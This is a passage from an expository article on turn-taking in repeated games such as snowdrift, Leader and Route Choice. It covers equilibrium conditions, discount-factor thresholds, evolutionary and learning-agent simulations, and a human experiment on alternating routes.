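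Sasidevan and Sinha also overstate how badly players do in the mixed equilibrium when T is very large. They say that both players would then defect and receive P. Both would defect in almost every meeting, but one of them would occasionally receive T, so each player's expected payoff approaches S as T grows. With T = 1,000, R = 2.25, S = 2 and P = 0, it is about 2.0005. If both players instead cooperated with the same probability, chosen to maximize their expected payoff, each could expect about 251.

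As the symmetry argument shows, players with nothing to tell them apart cannot reason their way to different roles. But they can follow the same rule and still act differently if the rule refers to something outside the payoffs. "Go on green and wait on red" is the same rule for every driver, but a traffic light shows different colours to drivers on crossing roads. A coin toss works too, if the players have agreed beforehand who takes which role on heads and on tails.

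Timing can distinguish players without such an agreement. Two drivers may be equally likely to reach a narrow stretch of road first, but on any given day one usually does. Biologists call a difference like this, which does not affect the players' payoffs, an uncorrelated asymmetry. It can settle who gives way only if both drivers notice it and interpret it the same way. If each thinks they arrived first, both will go.

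## What is stable when the same two players meet again and again?

Two players who meet repeatedly in snowdrift or Leader can take turns in the better role, and neither gains by breaking the pattern, however little they care about the future. Permanent mutual cooperation is stable in snowdrift only if both players care enough about the future, and it is never stable in Leader, however much they care.

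The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience. A player gives the next round δ times the weight of the present one, the round after that δ² times, and so on. A player with δ near 0 cares almost only about today, and one with δ near 1 cares about all rounds nearly equally. A stream of payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃, … is then worth

(1 − δ)(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ turns the sum into an average per round, so getting 2 in every round is worth 2.

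In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if neither player would gain by switching plans after any history, including those that the plans would never produce. This stricter condition excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

### Taking turns requires no patience

Suppose player 1 defects alone in odd rounds and player 2 defects alone in even rounds, and both follow this schedule whatever has happened before. A player who departs from it cannot change what the partner does later. In any game with T > R and S > P, each round of the schedule is a one-shot equilibrium, so departing lowers the player's payoff in that round and gains nothing later. Following the schedule is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

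The proof doesn't depend on δ or the number of rounds, so it holds for impatient players and for players who know they will meet exactly twice. Modica (2025), in *Notes for Repeated Games*, proves the same result for players who repeat a single one-shot equilibrium. The calendar differs only in switching between two such equilibria.

The proof fails in the turn-taking dilemma, where the player due to cooperate gains P − S by defecting. Suppose, as a deterrent, that both players defect for ever after any departure from the calendar. The player due to cooperate expects (S + δT)/(1 + δ) by complying and P by deviating, so complying is at least as good when

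δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

A harsher punishment could not lower this threshold, because a player in that game can always secure P by defecting. With Neill's product-release payoffs (T = 7, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the threshold is 1/6. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) gives an example with T = 6, R = 2.3, P = 2 and S = −1, where it is 3/4.

A known final round also matters in the turn-taking dilemma. Both players will defect in that round whatever has happened before, so the player due to cooperate in the round before it gains nothing later by doing so and defects too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players never take turns. In snowdrift and Leader, one player cooperating while the other defects is already an equilibrium of a single round, so the players can keep taking turns through the final round.

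### Permanent mutual cooperation in snowdrift

If both players are supposed to cooperate in every round, each can gain T − R by defecting once. Whether this is tempting depends on how far the partner can lower the deviator's payoff afterwards. The limit is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the partner can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

If the partner cooperates with probability p, the player expects pR + (1 − p)S from cooperating and pT + (1 − p)P from defecting. In snowdrift both payoffs rise with p, because R > S and T > P, so the partner does the most harm by always defecting. The player's best reply is then to cooperate, which makes the minmax payoff S.

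The partner can impose this punishment credibly. From the round after a defection, the deviator cooperates alone for ever and the partner defects for ever. Each of those rounds is a one-shot equilibrium, so neither player wants to abandon the punishment once it has begun. A deviator gets T once and S from then on, which is worth (1 − δ)T + δS. Cooperating is worth R. The deviation does not pay when

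δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

The condition is also necessary, because a deviator can get at least S in every later round, whatever the partner does. In the running example, the threshold is 0.25 at R = 2.75, 0.5 at R = 2.5 and 0.75 at R = 2.25.

Punishments milder than the harshest one require more patient players. One is for both players to respond to any defection by playing the one-shot mixed equilibrium forever. Another is Tit for Tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. After a single defection, two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting, so the deviator's payoff alternates between T and S, starting with T, instead of staying at R. This deters defection only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), and this threshold is below 1 only if S + T < 2R.

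| R | Deviator cooperates alone for ever | Return to the mixed equilibrium | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | Never |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Never |
| 1 (Leader) | Never | Never | Never |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest punishment is permanent mutual defection, which hurts both players, so both would like to end it. In snowdrift, the harshest punishment gives the punisher T, which is more than either player gets from mutual cooperation. A player who defected by mistake would therefore be stuck with S, because the partner would have no incentive to forgive.

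*From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* gives exact conditions for cooperative equilibria between strategies that remember only the previous round. In snowdrift, the lowest δ that meets these conditions is again (T − R)/(T − S). The paper also notes that no cooperative equilibrium exists when T − R exceeds δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). This is correct, but the bound is weak in snowdrift because a punished player can cooperate and get at least S, and so never has to accept P. At R = 2.25, the bound excludes only δ below 1/4, while the true threshold is 3/4.

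### Why no patience is enough in Leader

In Leader, S is larger than R, which changes the minmax calculation. As the partner's probability of cooperating rises from 0 to 1, the player's payoff from cooperating falls from S to R, while the payoff from defecting rises from P to T. The better of the two payoffs is lowest where they are equal, which is at the probability used in the one-shot mixed equilibrium. The minmax payoff therefore equals the payoff from that equilibrium. It is a weighted average of R and S, with positive weight on both, so it is greater than R in every Leader game. In the running example, the partner does the most harm by cooperating half the time, and the player still gets 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation.

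Permanent mutual cooperation, worth R to each player, is not an equilibrium for any δ, whatever punishments the players could devise. In every round, either player could instead work out how likely the partner is to cooperate given the history so far, and choose the best reply. This yields at least the minmax payoff in every round, which exceeds R, so the switch is profitable.

Modica uses a simpler definition of the minmax payoff, in which the punisher cannot randomise. The minmax payoff is then S in both games. This makes no difference in snowdrift, but in the Leader example it gives 2 instead of 1.5, which overstates what a player can be sure of against a partner who randomises. Both values are above R, so the conclusion does not change.

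The result rules out constant mutual cooperation, but patient players could still sustain an occasional round of it. If they both cooperated in one round out of five and took turns in the other four, each would average 2.2. When δ is close enough to 1, the threat of having to cooperate alone for ever, for a payoff of 2 a round, would deter either player from leaving this cycle. They would have no good reason to choose it, though, since plain turn-taking averages 2.5.

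### Who takes the worse role first

When players take turns and discount future payoffs, the one who defects first has a small permanent advantage. The first defector's payoff is (T + δS)/(1 + δ), and the first cooperator's is (S + δT)/(1 + δ). In the running example, these are about 2.53 and 2.47 at δ = 0.9, and about 2.67 and 2.33 at δ = 0.5.

Mutual cooperation would spare the first cooperator the wait. In snowdrift, that player still prefers turn-taking if S + δT > R(1 + δ), which means

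δ > (R − S)/(T − R).

At R = 2.25 the threshold for δ is 1/3. At R = 2.5 and R = 2.75 no δ below 1 is large enough, as the earlier comparison of averages suggests. In Leader the first cooperator prefers turn-taking at every δ, because S is greater than R.

So at R = 2.25, players patient enough to sustain mutual cooperation (δ of at least 0.75) would both rather take turns. This doesn't hold for every snowdrift game with S + T > 2R. At R = 2.4, mutual cooperation becomes sustainable at δ = 0.6, but the player who cooperates first prefers taking turns only when δ is above 2/3. A pair with δ = 0.65 could sustain either pattern and would disagree about which is better, unless they tossed a coin to decide who cooperates first, which would give each an expected 2.5.

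Lau and Mui describe a more elaborate remedy by V. Bhaskar. After the first round in which the players choose differently, the player who is behind takes the better role until their discounted total overtakes the other's, and then the roles switch. At δ = 0.9, the better role would go to player 1, then to player 2 twice, then to player 1 again. Lau and Mui find that this improves modestly on simple alternation, and note that people in experiments usually swap roles every round.

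### Starting without an agreement

The calendar requires the players to know who defects first. If they cannot arrange this, they can follow the one-round rule that Neill tested, which swaps roles after unequal choices and randomises after equal ones. Suppose they also randomise in the first round, and whenever they randomise, they cooperate with probability p, not necessarily 1/2.

Two players who follow this rule randomise until their choices differ, and from then on they alternate. In any round of randomising, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If W is the expected number of rounds up to and including the first unequal one, then W = 1 + [1 − 2p(1 − p)]W, so

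W = 1/(2p(1 − p)).

With fair coins, the expected wait W is 2 rounds, and the chance that the players still have not coordinated after five rounds is 1 in 32. Any other p makes the expected wait longer.

A fair coin gives the shortest wait, but the players may not be willing to use it. A player will randomise only if both actions are equally good, given that the first to defect alone gets the first good turn. Lau and Mui prove that in every game where S > P and S + T exceeds both 2R and 2P, exactly one probability meets this requirement. With that probability, the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every δ. The result covers Leader and the snowdrift game with R = 2.25, but not the snowdrift games with R = 2.5 or R = 2.75.

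Applying their formula at δ = 0.9 gives these results:

| | Probability of cooperating | Expected wait (rounds) | Value of the game to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift, R = 2.25 | 0.714 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Leader, R = 1 | 0.533 | 2.01 | 2.32 |

The snowdrift players wait longer because they usually both cooperate, but they lose less because mutual cooperation gives them 2.25. In both games the value is well above what the players would get by randomising separately in every round (2.18 in snowdrift and 1.5 in Leader).

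In the turn-taking dilemma, the same rule is an equilibrium only if δ > (P − S)/(T − P), which is also the threshold for the calendar. As δ falls towards this threshold, the probability that randomising players defect approaches 1, so turn-taking takes longer and longer to begin.

Lau and Mui show that a larger gap between the good and the bad turn always delays agreement in the turn-taking dilemma, but not always in Chicken. In their Chicken example, they set R = 90, P = 10, S + T = 200 and δ = 0.6, and vary the ratio of T to S. Their formula gives an expected wait of 2.2 rounds when T is twice S, but only about 2 rounds when it is four times S. At the smaller ratio, both players often cooperate at the same time, so the extra aggression that comes with a larger gap helps them choose different actions. When T is nine times S, they defect more than half the time, and the wait has started to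 lengthen again.

### Repairing a mistake

The one-round rule also restores turn-taking after a mistake. Here is one possible sequence in Leader at R = 1, when players randomise with a fair coin.

| Round | What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Players take turns | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 2 |
| 2 | Players swap | Cooperates | Defects | 2, 3 |
| 3 | Player 2 defects by mistake | Defects | Defects | 0, 0 |
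| 4 | Both toss coins, which agree | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Both toss again, and the coins differ | Cooperates | Defects | 2, 3 |
| 6 | Players swap | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 2 |

Player 2 made the mistake and still got the first good turn afterwards. A player who remembers only one round cannot prevent this, because after mutual defection both players remember the same thing, so neither can tell whose turn it was.

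Neill calculates what such mistakes cost in the turn-taking dilemma, and the same method works here. Let A be the average loss per player, compared with uninterrupted turn-taking, from the moment both begin tossing coins. Half the time they recover at once. A quarter of the time they both cooperate, lose 2.5 − R and toss again, and a quarter of the time they both defect, lose 2.5 and toss again. So

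A = ¼(A + 2.5 − R) + ¼(A + 2.5),

which gives A = (5 − R)/2. In Leader a mistaken defection costs each player 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 points on average, and a mistaken act of cooperation costs 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. In snowdrift at R = 2.25 the costs are 3.875 and 1.625.

Players who remember two rounds can recover from a mistake immediately. After mutual defection, they can see who also defected in the round before, and that player cooperates next. A mistaken defection then leads to only one bad round, in which each player loses 2.5 points. After mutual cooperation, they can see who missed a turn at defecting, and there are two sensible ways to respond. Neill's "patient" strategy lets that player take the missed turn, while the "impatient" strategy treats it as forfeited. Either strategy recovers at once when both players use it. But if a patient player misses a turn against an impatient partner, both defect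 in the next round because each thinks the turn is theirs. If the impatient player misses a turn instead, both cooperate again.

### Which one-round rules are stable

The rule above belongs to a larger class of strategies that Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, call self-alternating. These strategies remember only the previous round, and each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. A self-alternating strategy never cooperates after being the lone cooperator and always cooperates after being the lone defector. Its probabilities of cooperating after mutual cooperation (c) and after mutual defection (d) can vary.

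Stewart and Plotkin then ask which strategies are robust. In a very large population without discounting, a strategy is robust if no other strategy does better against it than it does against itself. For self-alternating strategies they derive two conditions:

c < 2(T − R)/(T − S) and d < (S + T − 2P)/(T − S).

The first limit is above 1 exactly when S + T > 2R, and the second is above 1 exactly when S > P. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, both limits are always met in Leader and in every snowdrift game where turn-taking beats mutual cooperation, so all self-alternating strategies are robust in these games. Their responses after both players make the same choice affect how quickly they return to alternating, but opponents cannot exploit those responses.

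At R = 2.75 the first condition does restrict them, because c must be below 0.5, the value for a fair coin. A partner who always cooperated would get 2.75 in every round of mutual cooperation and S only when the alternator defected. If the alternator were too likely to keep cooperating, the partner would average more than the 2.5 from taking turns.

Stewart and Plotkin also prove that only three other types of strategy can be robust: those that settle into mutual cooperation with their own copies, those that settle into mutual defection with them, and "equalizers", which fix the opponent's average payoff whatever the opponent does. Their conditions rule out the defecting type whenever S > P and the cooperating type whenever S > R. Both inequalities hold in Leader, so only alternators and equalizers remain. Equalizers don't resist replacement, because every rival does equally well against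 them.

Cooperating strategies can be robust in snowdrift, but only if they punish for long enough. Suppose R = 2.25 and a strategy always defects after being the lone cooperator. If the other player then cooperates, the strategy's probability of returning to cooperation must be below 1/3 in each round. A more forgiving strategy would let the other player profit from defecting and then making amends.

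### When one player commits first each round

Stewart and Plotkin's players move at the same time. In *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, LaPorte, Pracher and Pal ask what happens to an equilibrium if one player must move first in every round and the other sees that move before choosing. They call an equilibrium leader–follower stable if the second player cannot gain from seeing the move while the first player's strategy stays the same.

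This is easier to check than an ordinary equilibrium. The paper proves that when both strategies remember one round, only four deviations need testing: always cooperating, always defecting, copying the leader's current move, and doing the opposite of that move. An ordinary equilibrium requires testing 32 strategies.

The paper applies the test to pairs that use the same rule after the first round and repeat one of five possible fixed patterns without randomising.

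| Pattern | Snowdrift | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | If δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) | Never |
| Both always defect | Never | Never |
| Players take turns | Any δ | Any δ |
| Both cooperate, then both defect, and so on | Never | Never |
| The same player always cooperates alone | Any δ | Any δ |

The entries follow from the paper's inequalities if the probabilities after other histories are chosen suitably. The fourth pattern can occur only if R ≥ T. The paper's summary says this pattern cannot occur if T > P. That must be a slip, because stag hunts also have T > P and the paper says the pattern can occur in all of them.

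LaPorte, Pracher and Pal prove that every equilibrium of these five kinds is leader–follower stable, and so is every equilibrium between equalizers. Their example is a Leader game with T = 5, S = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and δ = 0.99. The two players take turns, and after a round in which both made the same choice, each cooperates with probability 0.2. While they alternate, seeing the partner's move in advance doesn't help, because it is already predictable. A player who deliberately matches the partner's choice, in order to see the partner's next random choice in advance, loses more than they gain.

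The result does not extend to longer memories. The paper's counterexample is a snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 3, S = 2.5 and P = 1. Each player cooperates if nobody has defected in the last two rounds, and otherwise cooperates with a probability of about 3/7. A player who defects once gains 2. If the defector then goes back to cooperating, they average about 2.71 a round instead of 3 until both players have cooperated twice in a row. This takes 7.8 rounds on average, and the defector loses about 2.2 over that time, so patient players do not defect. But a player who can see the partner's random choices does much better by defecting once and then always doing the opposite of the partner. That player earns 5 with probability 3/7 and 2.5 with probability 4/7, or about 3.57 a round on average.

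Leader–follower stability is also limited because it holds the partner's plan fixed, whether or not the partner would want to carry it out. Suppose the leader in a turn-taking pair visibly defects out of turn. The follower's plan is to defect too, for a payoff of P, but the follower would get the higher payoff S by cooperating. An impatient follower would cooperate, and the leader could then defect in every round.

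### Many other equilibria

Fixed roles are as stable as turn-taking. If player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates, every round is a one-shot equilibrium, so the earlier proof applies unchanged at any δ. In the running example, player 2 could try to break the pattern by defecting as well, at a cost of 2 in that round. If one such round were enough to establish turn-taking, with player 2 getting the next good turn, it would be worth the cost for δ above about 0.78. But an equilibrium in which player 1 never yields gives player 2 no such prospect. For strategies with one round of memory, the conditions in LaPorte, Pracher and Pal's paper show how stubborn player 1 must be. After mutual defection, player 1 must cooperate with a probability of at most

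(1 − δ)(S − P)/(δ(T − S)).

This is 0.22 at δ = 0.9 and 0.02 at δ = 0.99. The more patient the conceding player is, the less willing the other player can be to give way.

Stewart and Plotkin seem to contradict this by showing that a strategy of keeping the same roles is never robust. But they consider a single strategy that everyone uses. Its users fill each role half the time and average (S + T)/2, so a newcomer who always insists on the better role gets T against them. This can't happen between two particular players whose roles are already fixed.

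Patient players can sustain far more than these simple patterns. The folk theorem, which Modica sets out in several versions, applies to every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by mixing outcomes and that gives each more than the minmax payoff. For each such pair, some equilibrium yields approximately those averages if δ is close enough to 1. In the running example, some equilibria therefore give each player little more than 2 in snowdrift, or little more than 1.5 in Leader, although both could get 2.5.

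This variety remains when the number of rounds is fixed. Modica gives an equilibrium for 100 rounds of Chicken with T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. The players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection for 98 rounds, and then each defects alone once. If either player deviates, the other holds them to 2 a round until the end. Each player averages 3.03, compared with 4.5 from taking turns and 6 from mutual cooperation. Two players with one round of memory could not sustain this pattern, but these players can because they count rounds and remember any earlier deviation.

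The same device can support a good outcome. At R = 2.75, players who do not discount future payoffs can cooperate until two rounds remain and then take turns defecting alone. If one of them defects early, that player cooperates alone for the rest of the game. Defecting in the last round of mutual cooperation gains 0.25 but reduces the defector's payoff from the final two rounds from 5 to 4. This is impossible in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the final rounds, so players cannot use those rounds to reward or punish each other.

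Brocas and Carrillo (2021), in *Dynamic coordination in efficient and fair strategies*, conclude from the folk theorem that theory is of little use for predicting play in repeated games, because many payoffs are possible and many strategies support each one. For Leader, theory does firmly predict that players who respond well to each other will not cooperate in every round, but not whether they will share the better role or leave it to one player.

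## Do evolving strategies, learning agents and people take turns?

Simulated populations, learning programs and people all take turns in some games where S + T is greater than 2R. The inequality makes turn-taking more likely but does not guarantee it. Learning programs rewarded only for their own payoffs often settle into fixed roles, with the same player cooperating alone every time. In the experiment that tested the idea most directly, 17 of 24 pairs of people learned to take turns, but they had many rounds to learn and were given a hint.

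### The prediction

In snowdrift and Leader, taking turns and keeping fixed roles are both equilibria, so equilibrium theory can't predict which one players will reach. Dirk Helbing and colleagues conjectured in *How individuals learn to take turns* (2005) that players who meet often enough will tend to alternate if the two payoffs for choosing differently add up to more than twice the better payoff for choosing alike. Otherwise, players will tend to settle on the better of the two matching outcomes.

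In snowdrift, Leader and the prisoner's dilemma, R is greater than P, so the condition is S + T > 2R. In Deadlock and Route Choice, P is greater than R, so the condition is S + T > 2P. For the running example, the conjecture predicts turn-taking at R = 1 and R = 2.25, and mutual cooperation at R = 2.75 and at R = 2.5, where both patterns give the same payoff.

Leader is a poor test of this rule. It always satisfies both S + T > 2R and S > R, so finding turn-taking in Leader can't show which inequality matters. Better tests are games where S + T > 2R but S < R, such as snowdrift with R = 2.25 and the turn-taking dilemma.

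### Evolving strategies

In *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, Browning and Colman (2004) simulated evolution in Rapoport's four archetypes with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm stores each strategy as a string of genes, lets successful strategies reproduce more, and creates new ones by mutation and by combining parts of two parents. In Leader and Battle of the Sexes, genes for alternating took over almost completely. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the populations evolved mutual cooperation.

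The first pair of results fits the prediction whatever payoffs the simulation used, because the payoff ordering in those two games guarantees that S + T exceeds 2R. For Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction depends on the exact payoffs. Researchers often use the ranks 4 to 1 as payoffs for the archetypes. S + T is then 5 and 2R is 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, while both are 6 in Chicken. If Browning and Colman used these ranks, their Chicken players had nothing to gain by alternating, so the result can't be used to test the prediction for a snowdrift game like the one with R = 2.25.

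Helbing and colleagues say this question has been neglected because using ranks hides any benefit of alternating in Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock and Route Choice. Stark, one of Helbing's co-authors, similarly criticises Browning and Colman's study for looking for turn-taking only in the archetypes. Stark also lists other names for turn-taking, including "ST-reciprocity", which Jun Tanimoto and Hiroki Sagara use because the players exchange the payoffs S and T.

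Browning and Colman suggest that alternation can evolve without insight or communication. But something must first make the two players act differently. Two copies of a strategy that never randomises will make the same opening move, so they will have the same history to respond to and will keep making the same moves forever. Colman and Browning's 2009 explanation therefore requires genetic diversity, so that partners can have different strategies.

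### Tit for Tat and its suspicious variant

Much depends on this diversity in the model of repeated snowdrift that Ramazi and Cao (2019) study in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*. The model has a very large population with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit for Tat, and suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. Randomly matched players play a fixed number of rounds together. The population then changes by the replicator equation, so a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

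When a Tit for Tat player meets a suspicious one, they take turns. In the first round, Tit for Tat cooperates and the suspicious player defects. Each then copies the other's last move, so they swap roles every round. Two Tit for Tat players always cooperate, and two suspicious players always defect.

Ramazi and Cao prove that when R is below (S + T)/2, almost every population that starts with all four strategies ends in one of two stable states. In one, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors coexist in the same proportions as in the one-shot mixed equilibrium. In the other, Tit for Tat and its suspicious variant coexist. Which state the population reaches depends on the initial share of each strategy.

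The second state contains less turn-taking than one might expect. For an even number of rounds, the share of Tit for Tat players equals the best common probability of cooperating in a single meeting. The reason is that the mix of strategies works like a single act of private randomising. It decides whether two partners open alike or differently, and they then keep that relation for the entire game. At R = 2.25, Tit for Tat players make up 10/11 of the population, with these results:

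| Partners | What they do | Share of pairs | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tit for Tat players | Always cooperate | 82.6% | 2.25 |
| One of each | Take turns | 16.5% | 2.5 |
| Two suspicious players | Always defect | 0.8% | 0 |

Only about one pair in six takes turns. The population's average payoff is 2.27 per round, compared with 2.18 in the mixture of unconditional strategies and 2.5 if every pair took turns. Ramazi and Cao's theorems don't cover Leader, but if Tit for Tat and its suspicious variant were the only strategies, the same calculation would give 5/8 Tit for Tat players at R = 1, and 47% of pairs would take turns.

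When R rises above (S + T)/2, the alternating mixture disappears. At R = 2.75, for example, a population playing ten rounds ends either with unconditional cooperators and defectors, or with unconditional cooperators and Tit for Tat players who all cooperate in every round. The model therefore partly supports the prediction, since partners take turns in the long run only when this gives them a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. But even when R is below (S + T)/2, most pairs in the alternating mixture don't take turns, and no pairs do in the other stable state.

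The model can show only so much because none of its four strategies can take turns with a copy of itself. Neill's one-round rule can do this by randomising until the players' choices differ. Models tend to include few strategies and give them short memories because, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, the analysis becomes exponentially more complex as memory gets longer.

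### Learning by trial and error

Evolution replaces unsuccessful strategies with successful ones, whereas a learner changes its own strategy during play. Helbing and colleagues first tried, unsuccessfully, to explain turn-taking in Route Choice with the same kind of evolutionary equations that Ramazi and Cao use. Under these equations, both drivers ended up staying on the freeway, even when the strategies covered two, three or four rounds. A driver who alternates can be exploited in this game, because the other driver earns more by always taking the freeway than by also alternating.

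They then built a learning model in which each simulated driver has a rule for what to do next after every possible result of the last round. When a result comes up again, the driver compares its average payoff since that result last occurred with its average over the last two rounds. If the first average is lower, the driver reverses the rule for that result. Drivers also reverse rules at random, more often when their recent payoffs are poor. Only with these random changes did the simulated pairs learn to take turns, and they then alternated much as human pairs did.

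Helbing and colleagues used the same model to test the prediction directly in the prisoner's dilemma, with R = 0, P = −200, S = −300 and two values of T. Starting from mutual defection, the learners reached mutual cooperation when T was 100, which makes S + T = −200, less than 2R. They reached turn-taking when T was 500, which makes S + T = 200, more than 2R.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the result is partly built into the model. The rate of random changes depends on the gap between a learner's recent average and the best average the pair could reach, which the program supplies. In the game with T = 500, that best average is 100. Two learners who cooperate in every round average 0, so each still makes a random change in about 8% of rounds. If they take turns, they average 100 and the random changes stop. The learners therefore keep experimenting until they reach the outcome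 with the largest total, which is also the predicted outcome.

### Selfish and fairness-minded learners

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, Alex McAvoy and colleagues study learners that are not told what the best outcome is. Each learner starts with a random strategy that depends only on the previous round, then repeatedly considers small random changes and decides whether to keep each one. A selfish learner keeps any change that raises its own payoff. When the players' payoffs are close, a fairness-minded learner mostly keeps changes that raise their total, and when the payoffs are far apart, it mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap.

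The table shows where pairs usually ended up.

| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish and one fairness-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, S + T < 2R | Mutual defection | Mutual cooperation |
| Prisoner's dilemma, S + T > 2R | Mutual defection | Taking turns |
| Snowdrift, S + T < 2R | Often fixed roles | Mutual cooperation |
| Snowdrift, S + T > 2R | Often fixed roles | Taking turns |
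| Hero | Often fixed roles | Taking turns |

When the pair includes a fairness-minded learner, the prediction holds in every row, including the informative cases, where S + T exceeds 2R and S is below R. One example is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, where S + T is 8 and 2R is 6.

This success is explained by the payoffs. Taking turns gives the largest total and equal payoffs when S + T exceeds 2R, and mutual cooperation does otherwise, so a learner that seeks a large total and equal payoffs is seeking the predicted pattern. More surprisingly, only one of the players needs to be such a learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this learner can adopt a strategy that rewards a selfish partner for cooperating, and the partner then learns to cooperate for its own benefit.

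The prediction is much less accurate for two selfish learners. In snowdrift and Hero, they often end up with one player cooperating in every round and the other defecting. Their starting strategies and chance decide who gets which role. After that, neither can gain by a small change, because a cooperator who starts defecting gets P instead of S more often. When S + T exceeds 2R, this outcome gives the largest total payoff, but the players don't share it equally.

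McAvoy and colleagues did not simulate Leader. Leader has the same two one-sided equilibria as snowdrift and Hero, so selfish learners would probably get stuck in fixed roles too. At R = 1, one player would get 3 per round and the other 2. Both would get more than from mutual cooperation, so the cooperator would have even less reason to leave its role than in snowdrift.

Another of their games, a harmony game with R = 1, S = 2, T = 0.5 and P = 0, has the same structure as Route Choice. Swapping the names of the two actions gives T = 2, P = 1, S = 0.5 and R = 0, which is the Route Choice ordering. In more than 99% of runs, two selfish learners ended up both choosing the equivalent of the freeway every time, for a payoff of 1 each. When one of the two was fairness-minded, more than 99% of runs ended in turn-taking, for an average of 1.25 each.

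### Would fairness-minded learning spread?

McAvoy and colleagues also had the learning rules compete. When players have little time to learn, selfish learning wins in every game the researchers tried. When players have plenty of time, fairness-minded learning takes over in all the tested versions of the prisoner's dilemma and in snowdrift with S + T below 2R, but selfish learning can survive in Hero and in snowdrift with S + T above 2R.

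In the running example, suppose chance decides which of two selfish learners gets the better role. Each then expects an average of 2.5, whatever R is. At R = 2.75, a pair that learned to cooperate would earn more, so fairness-minded learners have an advantage. At R = 2.25, a pair that took turns would also average 2.5, so fairness-minded learners have no advantage. Selection that depends only on average payoffs can't favour taking turns over letting chance assign the roles when the total is the same. The same reasoning applies to Leader, so turn-taking can spread there through selection on learning rules only if it has some further advantage. For example, ending up in the worse role might do harm that the average payoff leaves out, and taking turns would reduce it.

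### The route-choice experiment

Helbing and colleagues had 24 pairs of people play Route Choice for about 300 rounds. If taking the side road counts as cooperating, the payoffs given earlier are T = 300, P = 0, S = −100 and R = −200. S + T is 200, which is greater than 2P = 0, so the prediction is that players will take turns on the freeway, averaging 100 each per round.

The participants knew what happened when both drivers took the freeway. They also knew that splitting up gave the highest average payoff, but at one driver's expense. The instructions also told them that everyone could average 100 points per round "with variable, situation-dependent decisions". The incentive was small. At one euro cent per 100 points, a player who took turns perfectly for 300 rounds would have earned 3 euros on top of any other payment.

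In 17 of the 24 pairs, the players gradually learned to take turns and kept doing so. In the first 50 rounds, most players averaged close to 0, as they would if both stayed on the freeway. Between rounds 250 and 300, the averages peaked at 100. One pair that Helbing and colleagues present as typical began alternating steadily only after about round 220. Most successful pairs swapped every round, but in three pairs each player kept the freeway for several rounds at a time.

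### What kept pairs from taking turns

Turn-taking can start only when one player leaves the freeway. That player loses 100 points in the round, while the partner gains 300. The first player benefits only if the partner leaves the freeway in return, but the partner does better in the short run by staying, so the first exchanges often broke down. Helbing and colleagues counted "cooperative episodes", which are two consecutive rounds in which the players took different roads and then swapped. According to their fitted curve, half of the pairs that succeeded needed no more than about seven such episodes before alternation lasted, and nine in ten needed no more than about 20.

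Some players hardly ever changed roads. If player 1 changes roads in a fraction r₁ of rounds and player 2 in a fraction r₂, they both change in the same round with probability r₁r₂. Half of these joint changes go in opposite directions and produce a cooperative episode, so the expected wait for one is

2/(r₁r₂)

rounds. If both players change roads in one round out of five, they wait 50 rounds on average. If one of them changes in only one round out of 20, the wait is 200 rounds, which is most of the experiment. The formula matched the data well. It gives only a minimum for the time needed, since the first episode may not last.

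In one of the pairs that failed to take turns, the player who changed roads less often earned more than the partner. Such stubbornness looks successful relative to the partner, but both players could have earned more by taking turns. Stubbornness can also spread, because a player whose offers to take turns go unanswered may stop making them.

People given the hint about "variable" decisions changed roads 75% more often than people in control experiments without it. If that increase applied equally to both players in a pair, it would cut the expected wait for a cooperative episode by about two thirds, for example from 50 rounds to 16. Of the 24 pairs, 17 succeeded, but all 24 knew what average they could reach and roughly how to reach it. Without the hint, fewer pairs would probably have succeeded in the time available.

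How often the players changed roads after both had taken the freeway was a good predictor of which pairs would succeed. Whether they tended to change after a loss and stay after a gain made little difference. When two pairs who had learned to alternate then played a four-person version together, they always quickly found a way to take turns, but four people without that experience rarely managed it within 300 rounds. This suggests that people find it harder to think of taking turns than to coordinate it.

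Even established turn-taking was not always fair. In one pair, a player sometimes stayed on the freeway out of turn for extra profit, and the partner kept alternating. Helbing and colleagues point out that the partner could have punished this by staying on the freeway too.

### How Leader differs from the route-choice experiment

Players in Leader should find it easier to start taking turns. At R = 1, defecting against a cooperator raises both players' payoffs, and so does cooperating with a defector. Neither player has to accept a lower payoff first and hope that the other reciprocates.

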